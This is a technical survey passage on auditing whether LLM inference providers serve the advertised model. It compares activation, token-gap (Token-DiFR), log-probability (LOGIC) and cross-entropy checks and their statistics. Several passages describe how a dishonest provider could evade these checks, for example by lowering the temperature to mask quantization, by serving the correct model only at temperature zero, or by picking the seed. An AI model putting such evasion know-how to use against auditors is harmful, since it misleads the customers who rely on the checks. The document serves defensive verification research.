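Moving to fp8 multiplied the share of tokens above 0.1 by between 28 and about 240. The ratios at 0.3 are even larger, but the figures for honest runs at that threshold come from very few tokens. If the 1,500 answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, 0.000085% of them would be about one token.

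Even 5% of tokens is only a few tokens in a short answer, so single answers are hard to judge. With thresholds meant to give a false positive rate of at most one in 100,000, the rule flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of fp8 answers, depending on the model and dataset, and 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model.

Low rates like these can be enough if the auditor checks many answers. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, the rule flags 1% of those, and the auditor checks 3,000 requests a day and tolerates up to three flags a day. The auditor would then expect three flags a day, and the provider would exceed the limit on about 35% of days. If the days are independent, the provider's chance of staying within the limit for a month is about two in a million.

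This calculation depends on the false positive rate, which is the weakest part of the evidence. No honest answer was flagged in the tests, so the paper fitted a curve to the tail of the honest results and extrapolated to get a rate below one in 100,000. Without this extrapolation, zero flags in 1,500 honest answers only rules out rates above about 0.2%. If the true rate were 0.1%, an honest provider would also average three flags a day and would fail as often as the cheating one. All the honest runs used the same GPU model, so the tests don't show how much mixed hardware would widen the distribution of honest results.

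The scheme reduces an honest provider's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Checking an answer in the protected processor takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating it on GPUs, so the scheme is practical only because the auditor selects few answers to check.

### Comparing the likeliest tokens

A full list of logits for one token takes about 257 kilobytes in bf16 with Llama 3.1's vocabulary, so a provider who reports logits to the verifier usually sends only the largest. Singh (2025), in *LOGIC*, describes a method that the company Inference.net built for its network of independently owned GPUs. At each position, the provider reports the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the 20 likeliest tokens, rounded to the nearest 0.001. After compression they take up 25 to 31 bytes per token. The check then has four steps:

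1. The verifier picks random positions in the generated text, 10 by default, and recomputes the top 20 at each.
2. It keeps only the tokens that appear in both parties' lists.
3. It pools the remaining log-probabilities from all positions into one list per party.
4. It applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two lists' cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value. The provider passes if the p-value is at least 0.95.

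Singh tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with the top 10 tokens. Honest runs on an H100 and an RTX 4090 scored above 0.999, an fp8 version scored about 0.150, and a model with 1 billion weights scored about 0.006.

The p-value doesn't have its usual meaning here, because the two lists describe the same positions and are almost copies of each other, so honest runs score close to 1. If the lists were independent samples from one distribution, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.95 would reject 95% of honest providers. The score also depends on the amount of data. With 400 values in each list, a gap of about 0.08 gives a p-value of 0.150. With 100 values in each, the same gap gives about 0.90, just below the threshold.

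Pooling also discards the information about which token had which probability. Suppose the verifier gives "yes" a log-probability of −0.1 and "no" one of −2.4, while the provider's model swaps the two values. The pooled lists are identical and the p-value is 1, although the total variation distance is about 0.81. Singh also tracks the correlation between paired values, which would reveal this swap, but the stated pass rule uses only the p-value.

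Dropping tokens that appear in only one list removes some of the strongest disagreements. Singh also records the overlap, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists, so two top-20 lists with 15 tokens in common score 15/25, or 0.6. Overlap alone has the same weakness as TOPLOC's mismatch count, because a tiny change can swap the 20th and 21st tokens.

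TOPLOC makes a proof for every 32 generated tokens as well as for the prompt, contrary to Singh's argument that it checks only prompt processing and so misses a provider who switches to a cheaper model for the answer. Neither TOPLOC nor Singh's method can catch a provider who generates the text with a cheap model and then runs the correct model over that text.

Even a few log-probabilities can reveal very small edits to a model if the verifier averages them over several requests to reduce noise. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the one-letter prompt "x" to a model and to an altered copy, and requested one output token. They averaged each token's log-probability over 10 requests and took the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. If a token was missing from one model's list, they gave it that list's lowest value. Across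 290 altered versions of five models, this distance had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for a test that used only generated text.

The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It had more trouble with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In one model, a LoRA step moved the weights by an l2 distance of 4.3 × 10^−9, about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. The method compares a service with its own earlier behaviour, so the verifier doesn't need the weights but can't tell whether the service ran the advertised model to begin with.

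### When two tokens nearly tie

Many services return only text. For these, the simplest measure is token agreement, the share of positions where the provider's token matches the verifier's. Suppose for now that the provider and verifier both always choose the token with the highest logit. Two cases, each with two possible tokens, A and B, show how token agreement can mislead.

| Case | A's lead in the verifier's logits | A's lead in the provider's logits | Tokens match | Total variation distance |
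|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding noise at a near tie | 0.01 | −0.01 | No | 0.005 |
| Altered model at a clear choice | 6 | 1 | Yes | 0.27 |

Token agreement penalizes the harmless difference and misses the large one.

Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100 maths problems in bf16 and again in fp16, and 59 of the answers differed. Where answers diverged, the top two logits were usually nearly tied. The median gap between them was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases they were exactly equal. In comparable positions from answers that agreed, the median gap was 5.9. Across six models and several benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different text in the two formats.

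Checking whether whole answers match often exaggerates the effect of such differences. On a coding benchmark, only 26.2% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% had the same pass or fail result. However, 19% of the same model's maths answers changed between right and wrong. Replaying the provider's tokens ensures that a near tie between two tokens causes at most one mismatch.

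Near ties can also help a verifier who can repeat a request many times. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the temperature approaches zero, prompts with tied top tokens become extremely sensitive to small changes in the model, while prompts with one clear top token reveal almost nothing. The software divides logits by the temperature before applying softmax. Giving one of two tied tokens a 0.01 lead in logits therefore raises its probability from 50% to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 73% at a temperature of 0.01.

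To find such prompts, they send each random input three times at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then track how often each answer appears. A single mismatch at a near tie means little, but a shift in these frequencies over many requests is evidence of a change. As with log-probability tracking, a new GPU or software version can also cause such a shift.

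### Sharing the random draw

Most services choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so two honest runs can pick different tokens even with identical logits. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, removes this source of disagreement by having both parties use the same random seed.

It relies on the Gumbel-max trick, a way of sampling that most serving programs already use. For each token in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computes the Gumbel noise *g* = −ln(−ln *u*). It multiplies the noise by the temperature *T*, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability that softmax gives it at that temperature.

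The verifier checks a token as follows:

1. It replays the text up to that position and computes its own logits.
2. It generates the same Gumbel noise from the shared seed.
3. It adds *T* × *g* to each logit to get a score for every token.
4. It subtracts the score of the provider's token from the highest score.

The result is zero if the provider's token is the verifier's own choice. Here is an example with three tokens and a temperature of 1:

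| | "cat" | "dog" | "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's logit | 5.00 | 4.60 | 3.00 |
| Shared noise | 0.30 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| Score | 5.30 | 5.28 | 2.80 |
| Gap if the provider reports this token | 0 | 0.02 | 2.50 |
| Probability without the shared noise | 55% | 37% | 7.5% |

If the provider reports "dog", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily cause. If it reports "fox", the gap is 2.50. The model would pick "fox" about once in 13 times, so its probability alone isn't suspicious. But with this noise, an honest provider would pick it only if its logits differed from the verifier's by a total of 2.50. The gap stays small when rounding flips a near tie, whereas token agreement counts the flip as a mismatch. Adding 5 to every logit also leaves the gap unchanged, because both scores rise equally.

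If the verifier's sampling settings exclude the reported token, the gap is infinite, and the method replaces it with a fixed maximum. The verifier then averages the gaps over many tokens.

Both parties need to use exactly the same sampling procedure. For example, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that some software skips the random draw when only one token remains after filtering, which puts the two random sequences out of step. The seed should come from the customer or from an agreed rule, because a provider who chose it could generate several answers and report the one it preferred.

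At temperature zero, sampling adds no random noise, so no shared seed is needed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this to check five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's average gap fell between those of the researchers' own bf16 run and their run with an fp8 attention cache. Silicon Flow, which advertised fp8, had a gap close to that of their fp8 run. The other three services had larger gaps, but two of them used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by running the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.

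### Matched and mixed hardware

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match exactly between honest parties that share a seed, though their detailed results vary by model. The verifier always used vLLM on an H200, as did the altered runs.

| Provider's run | Llama 3.1 8B, tokens matching | Llama 3.1 8B, average gap | Qwen3-30B-A3B, tokens matching | Qwen3-30B-A3B, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
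| Honest, same setup | 99% | 0.00 | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Honest, A100 | 99% | 0.00 | 97% | 0.02 |
| Honest, Hugging Face software | 99% | 0.00 | 95% | 0.06 |
| fp8 attention cache | 97% | 0.01 | 96% | 0.02 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 0.04 | 93% | 0.05 |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 0.51 | 85% | 0.27 |

Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched. In most positions, one token is so far ahead that the noise doesn't change which token is chosen. Those positions give the verifier little information, so Token-DiFR needs many tokens.

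For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, it could reliably detect large changes such as 4-bit weights within 100 to 500 tokens. An attention cache stored in fp8 typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Adding other GPU types and software to the honest pool made almost no difference for these two models.

Changes were harder to detect with Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the provider and verifier had the same setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest changes. The next table shows the results when the honest pool also included A100s and runs split across four GPUs.

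| Tokens averaged | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, restricted AUC | fp8 cache, AUC | fp8 cache, restricted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9776 | 0.7915 | 0.8317 | 0.5372 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.9768 | 0.9218 | 0.5866 |
| 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9786 | 0.7177 |
| 3,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9976 | 0.9302 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The paper's main result is that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an ordinary AUC above 0.999. A verifier who can accept only 1% false alarms needs up to 1,000 tokens in this setting. Even 10,000 tokens were not enough to detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1, for which the restricted AUC was about 0.5.

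An honest run on an A100 has the same average gap, to two decimals, as an fp8 cache on the verifier's own setup. Honest Hugging Face runs have a larger average gap than 4-bit weights, and including those runs in the honest pool made the fp8 cache hard to detect too. The 4-bit model remained easy to detect, probably because the averages leave out tokens with infinite gaps, which made up 1.1% of its tokens but only 0.24% of the Hugging Face run's.

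A verifier can avoid much of this by calibrating separately for each GPU type and software package, but it then has to know which ones the provider used. A provider could exploit this by claiming to use the setup with the widest honest range.

### Cross-entropy without a shared seed

If the provider won't share its seed, the verifier can use cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p* over the reported tokens, where *p* is the probability the verifier's model gives each one. In the example, "cat" scores 0.59, "dog" 0.99 and "fox" 2.59. An honest provider often has to pick "dog" or "fox", so its scores vary a great deal. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that cross-entropy needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as quantization.

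Cross-entropy does better at detecting a change of temperature. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which directly raises the average cross-entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 increased the average from about 0.51 to 0.62. Cross-entropy could also detect this change in the mixed Qwen3-30B-A3B pool, where the average gap failed.

The same sensitivity makes it easy for a dishonest provider to cheat. Quantization tends to make the text slightly less likely under the correct model, and lowering the temperature makes it more likely again. Karvonen and colleagues tuned the temperature of quantized Llama models to cancel the effect, which reduced detection by cross-entropy almost to chance. With 4-bit weights, a temperature of 0.89 lowered the average cross-entropy from 0.56 to 0.46, somewhat below the honest 0.51. Their test treated only high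 values as suspicious. A test that also flagged low values might have caught this provider, but a provider could tune the temperature more carefully. Adjusting the temperature didn't help against Token-DiFR, where the average gap was 0.05 with the adjustment and 0.04 without it.

Cross-entropy also depends on the subject of the text. A list of consecutive numbers is much more predictable than a list of random ones, so an honest provider's average changes with its customers' requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by taking the difference between each token's −ln *p* and its expected value under the model's distribution at that position. It sums these differences over an answer and divides by the standard deviation expected for the total. An answer from the correct model should usually score between −2 and 2, whatever its subject.

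Honest services may also use temperatures and other settings they don't disclose. Mei and colleagues therefore find the single temperature that brings the total score of a batch of answers closest to zero, and count the answers that still score above 3. They set the threshold by generating answers from the correct model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations and using the strictest limit that allows for all of them.

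In a test on 26 honest services with 200 requests each, the method's false positive rate was at most 6.9% for any service. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Counting answers with a high cross-entropy never detected it more than 13% of the time. The acceptable configurations include 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so the method is designed to detect a different model, not a quantized copy. In one setting, it almost never detected the previous release of the same model.

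Using only the 20 most likely tokens at each position greatly weakened the test on long answers. Its detection rate for the previous release of one model, served by another provider, fell from 69% to 8%. The tokens that reveal a different model are often ones the correct model ranks below its top 20. A scheme such as LOGIC, which compares only the most likely tokens, discards this evidence.

### What tokens and activations each leave unchecked

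A check on activations can't show that the model generated the text. Token-DiFR usually can, because text from another source is unlikely to follow the shared noise. The method detected a wrong seed within about 100 tokens, even in the mixed Qwen3-30B-A3B pool, and text from another source should produce gaps at least as large.

But tokens give only a coarse picture of the forward pass. In that same pool, Token-DiFR needed about 1,000 tokens to detect 4-bit weights at a low false positive rate, while Activation-DiFR needed about four. Many answers are shorter than 1,000 tokens, so a token check usually tests a batch of answers, whereas an activation check can test a single one. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both when a customer needs high confidence, though the provider then has to share its seed and record activations.

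## Widespread small changes and rare large ones

A verifier that compares activations or tokens gets thousands of separate differences and has to turn them into one score. It can add them all up, as the l2 distance does, or take the largest, as the maximum error does. Storing weights in fewer bits changes nearly every activation slightly, so adding up the differences works better for detecting it. A software bug, or a provider who favours one word, may change only a few numbers but by large amounts, so the maximum works better in those cases.

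### A calculation for 4,096 activations

Suppose the honest differences between two vectors of 4,096 activations are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. Each squared difference has mean *s*² and variance 2*s*⁴. The squared l2 distance therefore has mean 4,096*s*² and standard deviation √(2 × 4,096) × *s*², or about 90*s*².

An edit with l2 norm *E* raises the average by *E*². Raising it by three standard deviations requires an *E*² of about 271*s*², or an *E* of about 16.5*s*. If the provider spreads this edit evenly across the 4,096 activations, each one moves by 16.5*s*/√4,096, or about 0.26*s*.

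The maximum error can't detect an edit that moves every activation by 0.26*s*. The largest of 4,096 honest differences is typically about 3.8*s* and exceeds 4.7*s* in 1% of honest runs, and the edit hardly changes these figures. But if the provider changes a single activation by 6*s*, the maximum error will usually exceed 4.7*s*. The same change adds only 36*s*² to the squared l2 distance, which is 0.4 of its standard deviation across honest runs.

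The next table gives the share of altered runs that each distance would catch if its threshold wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs. The percentages are calculated from the bell-curve assumption.

| Edit | Change per altered activation | Caught by l2 | Caught by maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm 16.5*s*, all 4,096 activations | 0.26*s* | 73% | 2% |
| Norm 16.5*s*, 256 activations | 1.0*s* | 73% | 4% |
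| Norm 16.5*s*, 64 activations | 2.1*s* | 73% | 24% |
| Norm 16.5*s*, 16 activations | 4.1*s* | 73% | 99% |
| One activation | 6*s* | 3% | 90% |

The two distances do equally well for an edit of norm 16.5*s* when the provider alters about 32 activations, less than 1% of the vector.

Statisticians face the same choice when they test whether any of a long list of averages differs from zero. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains that tests based on a sum usually work well when most of the averages differ from zero, while tests based on a maximum usually work well when only a few do. *A Bootstrap Hypothesis Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2023) proves a version of this for l*p* norms, which raise each difference to the power *p* before adding. The higher the power, the more the largest difference dominates.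 With 4,096 elements and *p* = 8, the norm is at most 2.8 times the largest difference, so the two behave similarly.

Some tests fall between these extremes. Zhang (2015), in *Testing High Dimensional Mean Under Sparsity*, proposes a "maximum sum-of-squares" test. When the elements are independent, this amounts to adding the squares of the *k* largest differences. *Adaptive L-statistics for high dimensional test problem* (2024) warns that tests using only the *k* largest values can still miss a change that affects many elements.

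The verifier could also add fourth powers instead of squares. In the bell-curve example, the evenly spread edit would raise that sum by 2.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.0 for squares. The single change of 6*s* would raise it by 2.4, compared with 0.4 for squares. These figures rely heavily on the bell curve, but under that assumption fourth powers look like a good compromise.

### Heavy tails, correlated errors and outliers

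Suppose that one element in a thousand, at an unpredictable position, has honest noise with a standard deviation of 10*s* instead of *s*. Each vector then has about four such elements. The standard deviation of the squared l2 distance rises from 90*s*² to about 360*s*², so an edit needs a norm of 33*s*, twice as much as before, to stand out by three standard deviations. The maximum error loses more sensitivity, because its 1% threshold rises from 4.7*s* to about 30*s*. The sum of fourth powers becomes useless for detecting the evenly spread edit of norm 16.5*s*, which now raises it by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

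With even heavier tails, the difference between summing and taking the maximum disappears. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier result that when the noise has infinite variance, the largest term dominates the sum.

The verifier can limit the damage by clipping, which replaces any difference larger than a chosen cap with the cap itself. With a cap of 4*s*, the standard deviation of the squared l2 distance falls back to about 94*s*², and the verifier can detect a widespread edit almost as well as before. But a single altered activation can now add at most 16*s*² to the squared distance, no matter how far the provider moves it.

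Correlated errors mainly affect metrics that sum over elements. Under Feng and colleagues' assumptions, the variance of the squared l2 distance is 2*s*⁴ times the sum of the squared correlations over all pairs of elements, including each element paired with itself. If every pair of different elements has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 90*s*² to about 590*s*², and an edit needs a norm of about 42*s* to stand out by three standard deviations. For the maximum error, a threshold calculated for independent, normally distributed errors still keeps the false alarm rate to at most 1%, but it may be higher than necessary.

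Shi gives an extreme example of shared error. A program multiplies 4,096 ones by 1.005859375, which bf16 rounds up by about 0.002, and adds the results. All 4,096 products contain the same rounding error, so the total is off by exactly 8. A model that treats the errors as independent predicts an error of at most 1.42 and would reject every correct run.

An outlier can be worse than either problem. If the noise in one activation has a standard deviation of 100*s* across honest runs, it alone gives the squared l2 distance a standard deviation of about 14,000*s*² and pushes the maximum error above 100*s* in about a third of those runs. Outliers that stay in the same dimension are easier to correct for, because the verifier can divide the error in each dimension by that dimension's noise level in honest runs. This doesn't work for large errors whose positions change from run to run.

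### Pooling scores over tokens

The verifier faces the same choice when it combines scores from many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues usually clip each score at a high percentile of honest scores and then take the average. In Token-DiFR, a token that the verifier's sampling settings exclude has an infinite gap, which clipping reduces to that percentile value.

The best cap depends on the edit. Clipping at the 99.9th percentile generally worked well for detecting quantization. Quantization causes many moderate gaps, so a low cap removes extreme gaps from honest runs while losing little of the signal. Clipping at the 99.999th percentile was better for rare bugs, because they produce a few very large gaps and a low cap removes much of that evidence. In some cases, choosing a suitable cap reduced the number of tokens needed for a given AUC by more than a factor of five.

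Karvonen and colleagues cite a rare sampling bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. To simulate a rare bug, they altered the sampler so that, for 1% of tokens, it ignored the logits and picked at random from the *k* most likely tokens, with *k* set to 2 or 32.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap detected both versions after a modest number of tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with several kinds of honest hardware in the pool, it could not separate the *k* = 2 bug from honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues then tried a tail-weighted average, which sets every score below the honest 99.99th percentile to zero and clips the rest at a cap. With 10,000 tokens, this detected the bug with an AUC of 1.0, counting only false positive rates up to 1%. The cap is the 99.99th percentile in the appendix text but the 99.999th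 in the figure caption. With the lower cap, the method counts the tokens that reach the 99.99th percentile.

Their score tables for Qwen3-30B-A3B help explain the result. The gap columns in the next table leave out tokens with infinite gaps, which have their own column.

| Run | Average gap | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Infinite gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, H200 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.01% |
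| Honest, A100 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 4.02 | 6.53 | 0.11% |
| fp8 attention cache | 0.02 | 0.52 | 1.80 | 3.62 | 0.40% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 1.35 | 3.07 | 4.88 | 1.14% |
| Sampling bug, *k* = 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 5.03 | 0.31% |

The honest A100 run has larger gaps than the run with the bug, both on average and at all three percentiles. On any of these measures, a threshold high enough to accept the honest run would also accept the run with the bug. The bug stands out only in the last column, where it would produce about 31 infinite gaps in 10,000 tokens, compared with about 11 in the honest A100 run. The tail-weighted average gives these tokens the highest possible score, so it probably detected the bug mainly because the bug produced more of them.

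A simple count of infinite gaps would be higher for all three altered runs in the table than for any honest vLLM run. It would also be higher for a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1, which produced infinite gaps for 0.40% of tokens and which the average gap failed to detect. But the count would miss a wrong random seed, which produced them for only 0.01% of tokens and which the average gap detects easily. The margin between honest and altered runs is also small, because honest runs in the Hugging Face software had a rate of 0.24%.

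Karvonen and colleagues also tested a likelihood score that gives large gaps more weight, since it grows roughly with the square of the gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, with their smaller noise setting, the *k* = 2 bug had an average score of 11.8, while no honest run scored above 0.94. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the bug scored 8.8, but the honest A100 run scored 41, almost as high as 4-bit weights at 44. Squaring hid the bug on Qwen because honest runs had heavier tails there than on Llama, where squaring made the bug stand out.

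### Mean, median, percentile and maximum

The **mean** uses every token and becomes steadily more precise as the sample grows, but it can hide a large local error. One gap of 9 among 10,000 tokens raises it by only 0.0009. Shi found two faults that altered the losses of individual rows in a program. The test measured only the average loss and missed both, but checking the rows separately caught them.

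The size of extreme values doesn't affect the median as long as they make up less than half of the sample. If the scores are normally distributed, the median's standard error is about 25% larger than the mean's, so it needs about 57% more tokens for the same precision. The median suits measures that are nonzero for most elements, such as TOPLOC's mantissa differences, for which a verifier can check both the median and the mean. It doesn't work for token gaps. In every run in the table above, at least 90% of the finite gaps are zero to two decimals, so the median is zero whether or not the provider cheated.

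**Percentiles.** High percentiles are sensitive to changes in a small share of tokens, but one bad token can't determine the result. They are less stable than the mean because they depend on few observations. Only about 10 of 10,000 tokens lie above the 99.9th percentile, and the number above a threshold fixed at that level varies by about a third from sample to sample. An edit that affects fewer than one token in a thousand may leave this percentile unchanged. TAO checks 22 percentiles of both absolute and relative error, which covers most of the distribution but creates many chances for a false alarm.

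The maximum gap can reveal a single altered token, but one extreme token can determine it, and it grows with sample length. In the honest A100 run, about one finite gap in 1,000 exceeded 4.02, one in 10,000 exceeded 6.53, and one in 100,000 exceeded 9.13. A verifier that calibrates its threshold on short answers will therefore reject too many long ones, so it needs a separate threshold for each length or a fixed number of tokens per check.

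The verifier must also choose how to combine calibration runs. Sarkar uses the 95th percentile of the maxima in correct runs, so that one unusual run doesn't determine the tolerance. An earlier proposal that Sarkar cites takes the largest error in 100,000 trials and adds 20%. Using the largest error makes false alarms less likely, but a single extreme trial can make the tolerance too loose for every later check.

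### Running several distances together

Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several simple detectors in parallel, each tuned to a different kind of failure. Once the verifier has computed the logits, extra scores take very little additional compute.

The main drawback is more false alarms. If five independent checks each flag 1% of honest runs, an honest run has a 0.99^5, or 95.1%, chance of passing all five, so the verifier would flag 4.9% of honest runs. Distances computed from the same run often share noise, so the actual rate could be anywhere from 1%, if the checks always fail together, to 5%, if no two ever fail on the same run.

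The verifier can bring the total false positive rate back to about 1% by allowing each of the five checks 0.2%. If the noise isn't heavy-tailed, this makes detection only slightly harder. In the bell-curve example, allowing 0.5% each for the l2 distance and the maximum error raises the maximum error's threshold from 4.7*s* to 4.85*s*. The edit needed to bring the average squared l2 distance up to its threshold grows from a norm of 14.6*s* to 15.4*s*. Together, the two checks catch about 65% of the evenly spread edits and 88% of the single changes of 6*s*. Using only the better distance for each kind of edit would catch 73% and 90%, but the verifier would have to know in advance which kind to expect. With heavy-tailed noise, lowering the false positive rate can raise the thresholds much more.

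The l2 distance and the maximum error also work well together because each can provide evidence that the other doesn't. Feng and colleagues prove that for normally distributed noise without strong correlations, the sum of squares and the maximum become nearly independent as the number of elements grows. The verifier can therefore combine the two results instead of requiring one check to fail alone. Fisher's method multiplies their p-values, where each p-value is the chance that an honest run would score at least as high. If the p-values are 0.03 and 0.04, neither check alone would flag the run at a 1% limit. But their product is 0.0012, and two independent p-values from an honest run have a product that small only 0.9% of the time, so the combined test would flag it.

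*Asymptotic Independence of the Quadratic form and Maximum of Independent Random Variables* (2022) tested this combination in simulations with 200 variables, including some with heavier-tailed noise than a normal distribution. In most cases, the combination matched tests based on the maximum when few averages had changed and beat them when many had. The simulations did not include neural networks, whose errors can be strongly correlated, so a verifier should measure the combined false positive rate on honest runs instead of relying on the formula.

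It also helps to choose checks that miss different edits. In *Measuring the Checker*, two test inputs per problem, chosen to complement each other, caught 98.0% of the planted faults, compared with 83.1% for the benchmark's five random inputs. The chosen pairs also caught 94.8% of faults that weren't used to select them. Distances might behave the same way, in which case two that miss different edits would be more useful than five similar ones.

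A verifier can reduce false alarms further by repeating any failed check on fresh data before accusing the provider. With five checks that each have a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that an honest provider fails the same check twice is about 5 × 0.01², or 0.05%. This assumes the noise in the two samples is independent. However, Shi found that correct programs can have a consistent bias, including one in a library whose error had the same direction in every run. A repeat on the same hardware could reproduce such an error, and averaging more runs would only make the bias look more significant.

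### An experiment to settle the choice

No published study appears to have scored all the main distances on the same honest and altered runs at one false positive rate. Several come close:

- Karvonen and colleagues compared token gaps, exact matches, cross-entropy, TOPLOC and projected activations on the same models at a 1% false positive rate. They didn't include maximum activation error, ULP distance or cosine similarity, and they tested only a few strengths of each edit.
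- Sarkar recorded maximum, mean, percentile, relative and ULP errors for the same test results, but calibrated a tolerance only for the maximum absolute error.
- Shi's 400 tuned settings all belonged to the atol and rtol family.
- *Measuring the Checker* scored its planted faults only with the atol and rtol rule.

In a decisive experiment, researchers would save the complete activations and logits from each run so that they could later apply any distance to the same data. The honest runs should cover several GPU types, batch sizes and software packages. The edits should vary in strength, such as quantizing one layer, then four, then all of them. Some edits should have the same total size but affect 1, 16, 256 or all 4,096 activations, to test the trade-off between the l2 distance and the maximum error directly.

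Each distance's threshold would be set on half of the honest runs, and its actual false positive rate would be measured on the other half. With 10,000 independent honest checks there, a 1% rate produces about 100 false alarms, give or take 10. Detection rates would be hard to compare if the distances had different false positive rates. For example, one published testing recipe in *Measuring the Checker* detected 86.2% of faults, more than the official test, but it also rejected correct programs 107 times.

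Storage would not be a serious obstacle. For a model like Llama 3.1-8B, the last-layer activations and full logits for a million tokens would take about 265 gigabytes in bf16. Storing them for nine setups, as many as Karvonen and colleagues ran for each model, would take about 2.4 terabytes.

The main result should be the weakest edit of each kind that each distance can reliably detect. Researchers could also record which distances miss each edit, then use half of the edits to choose the best pair of distances and the other half to test it.
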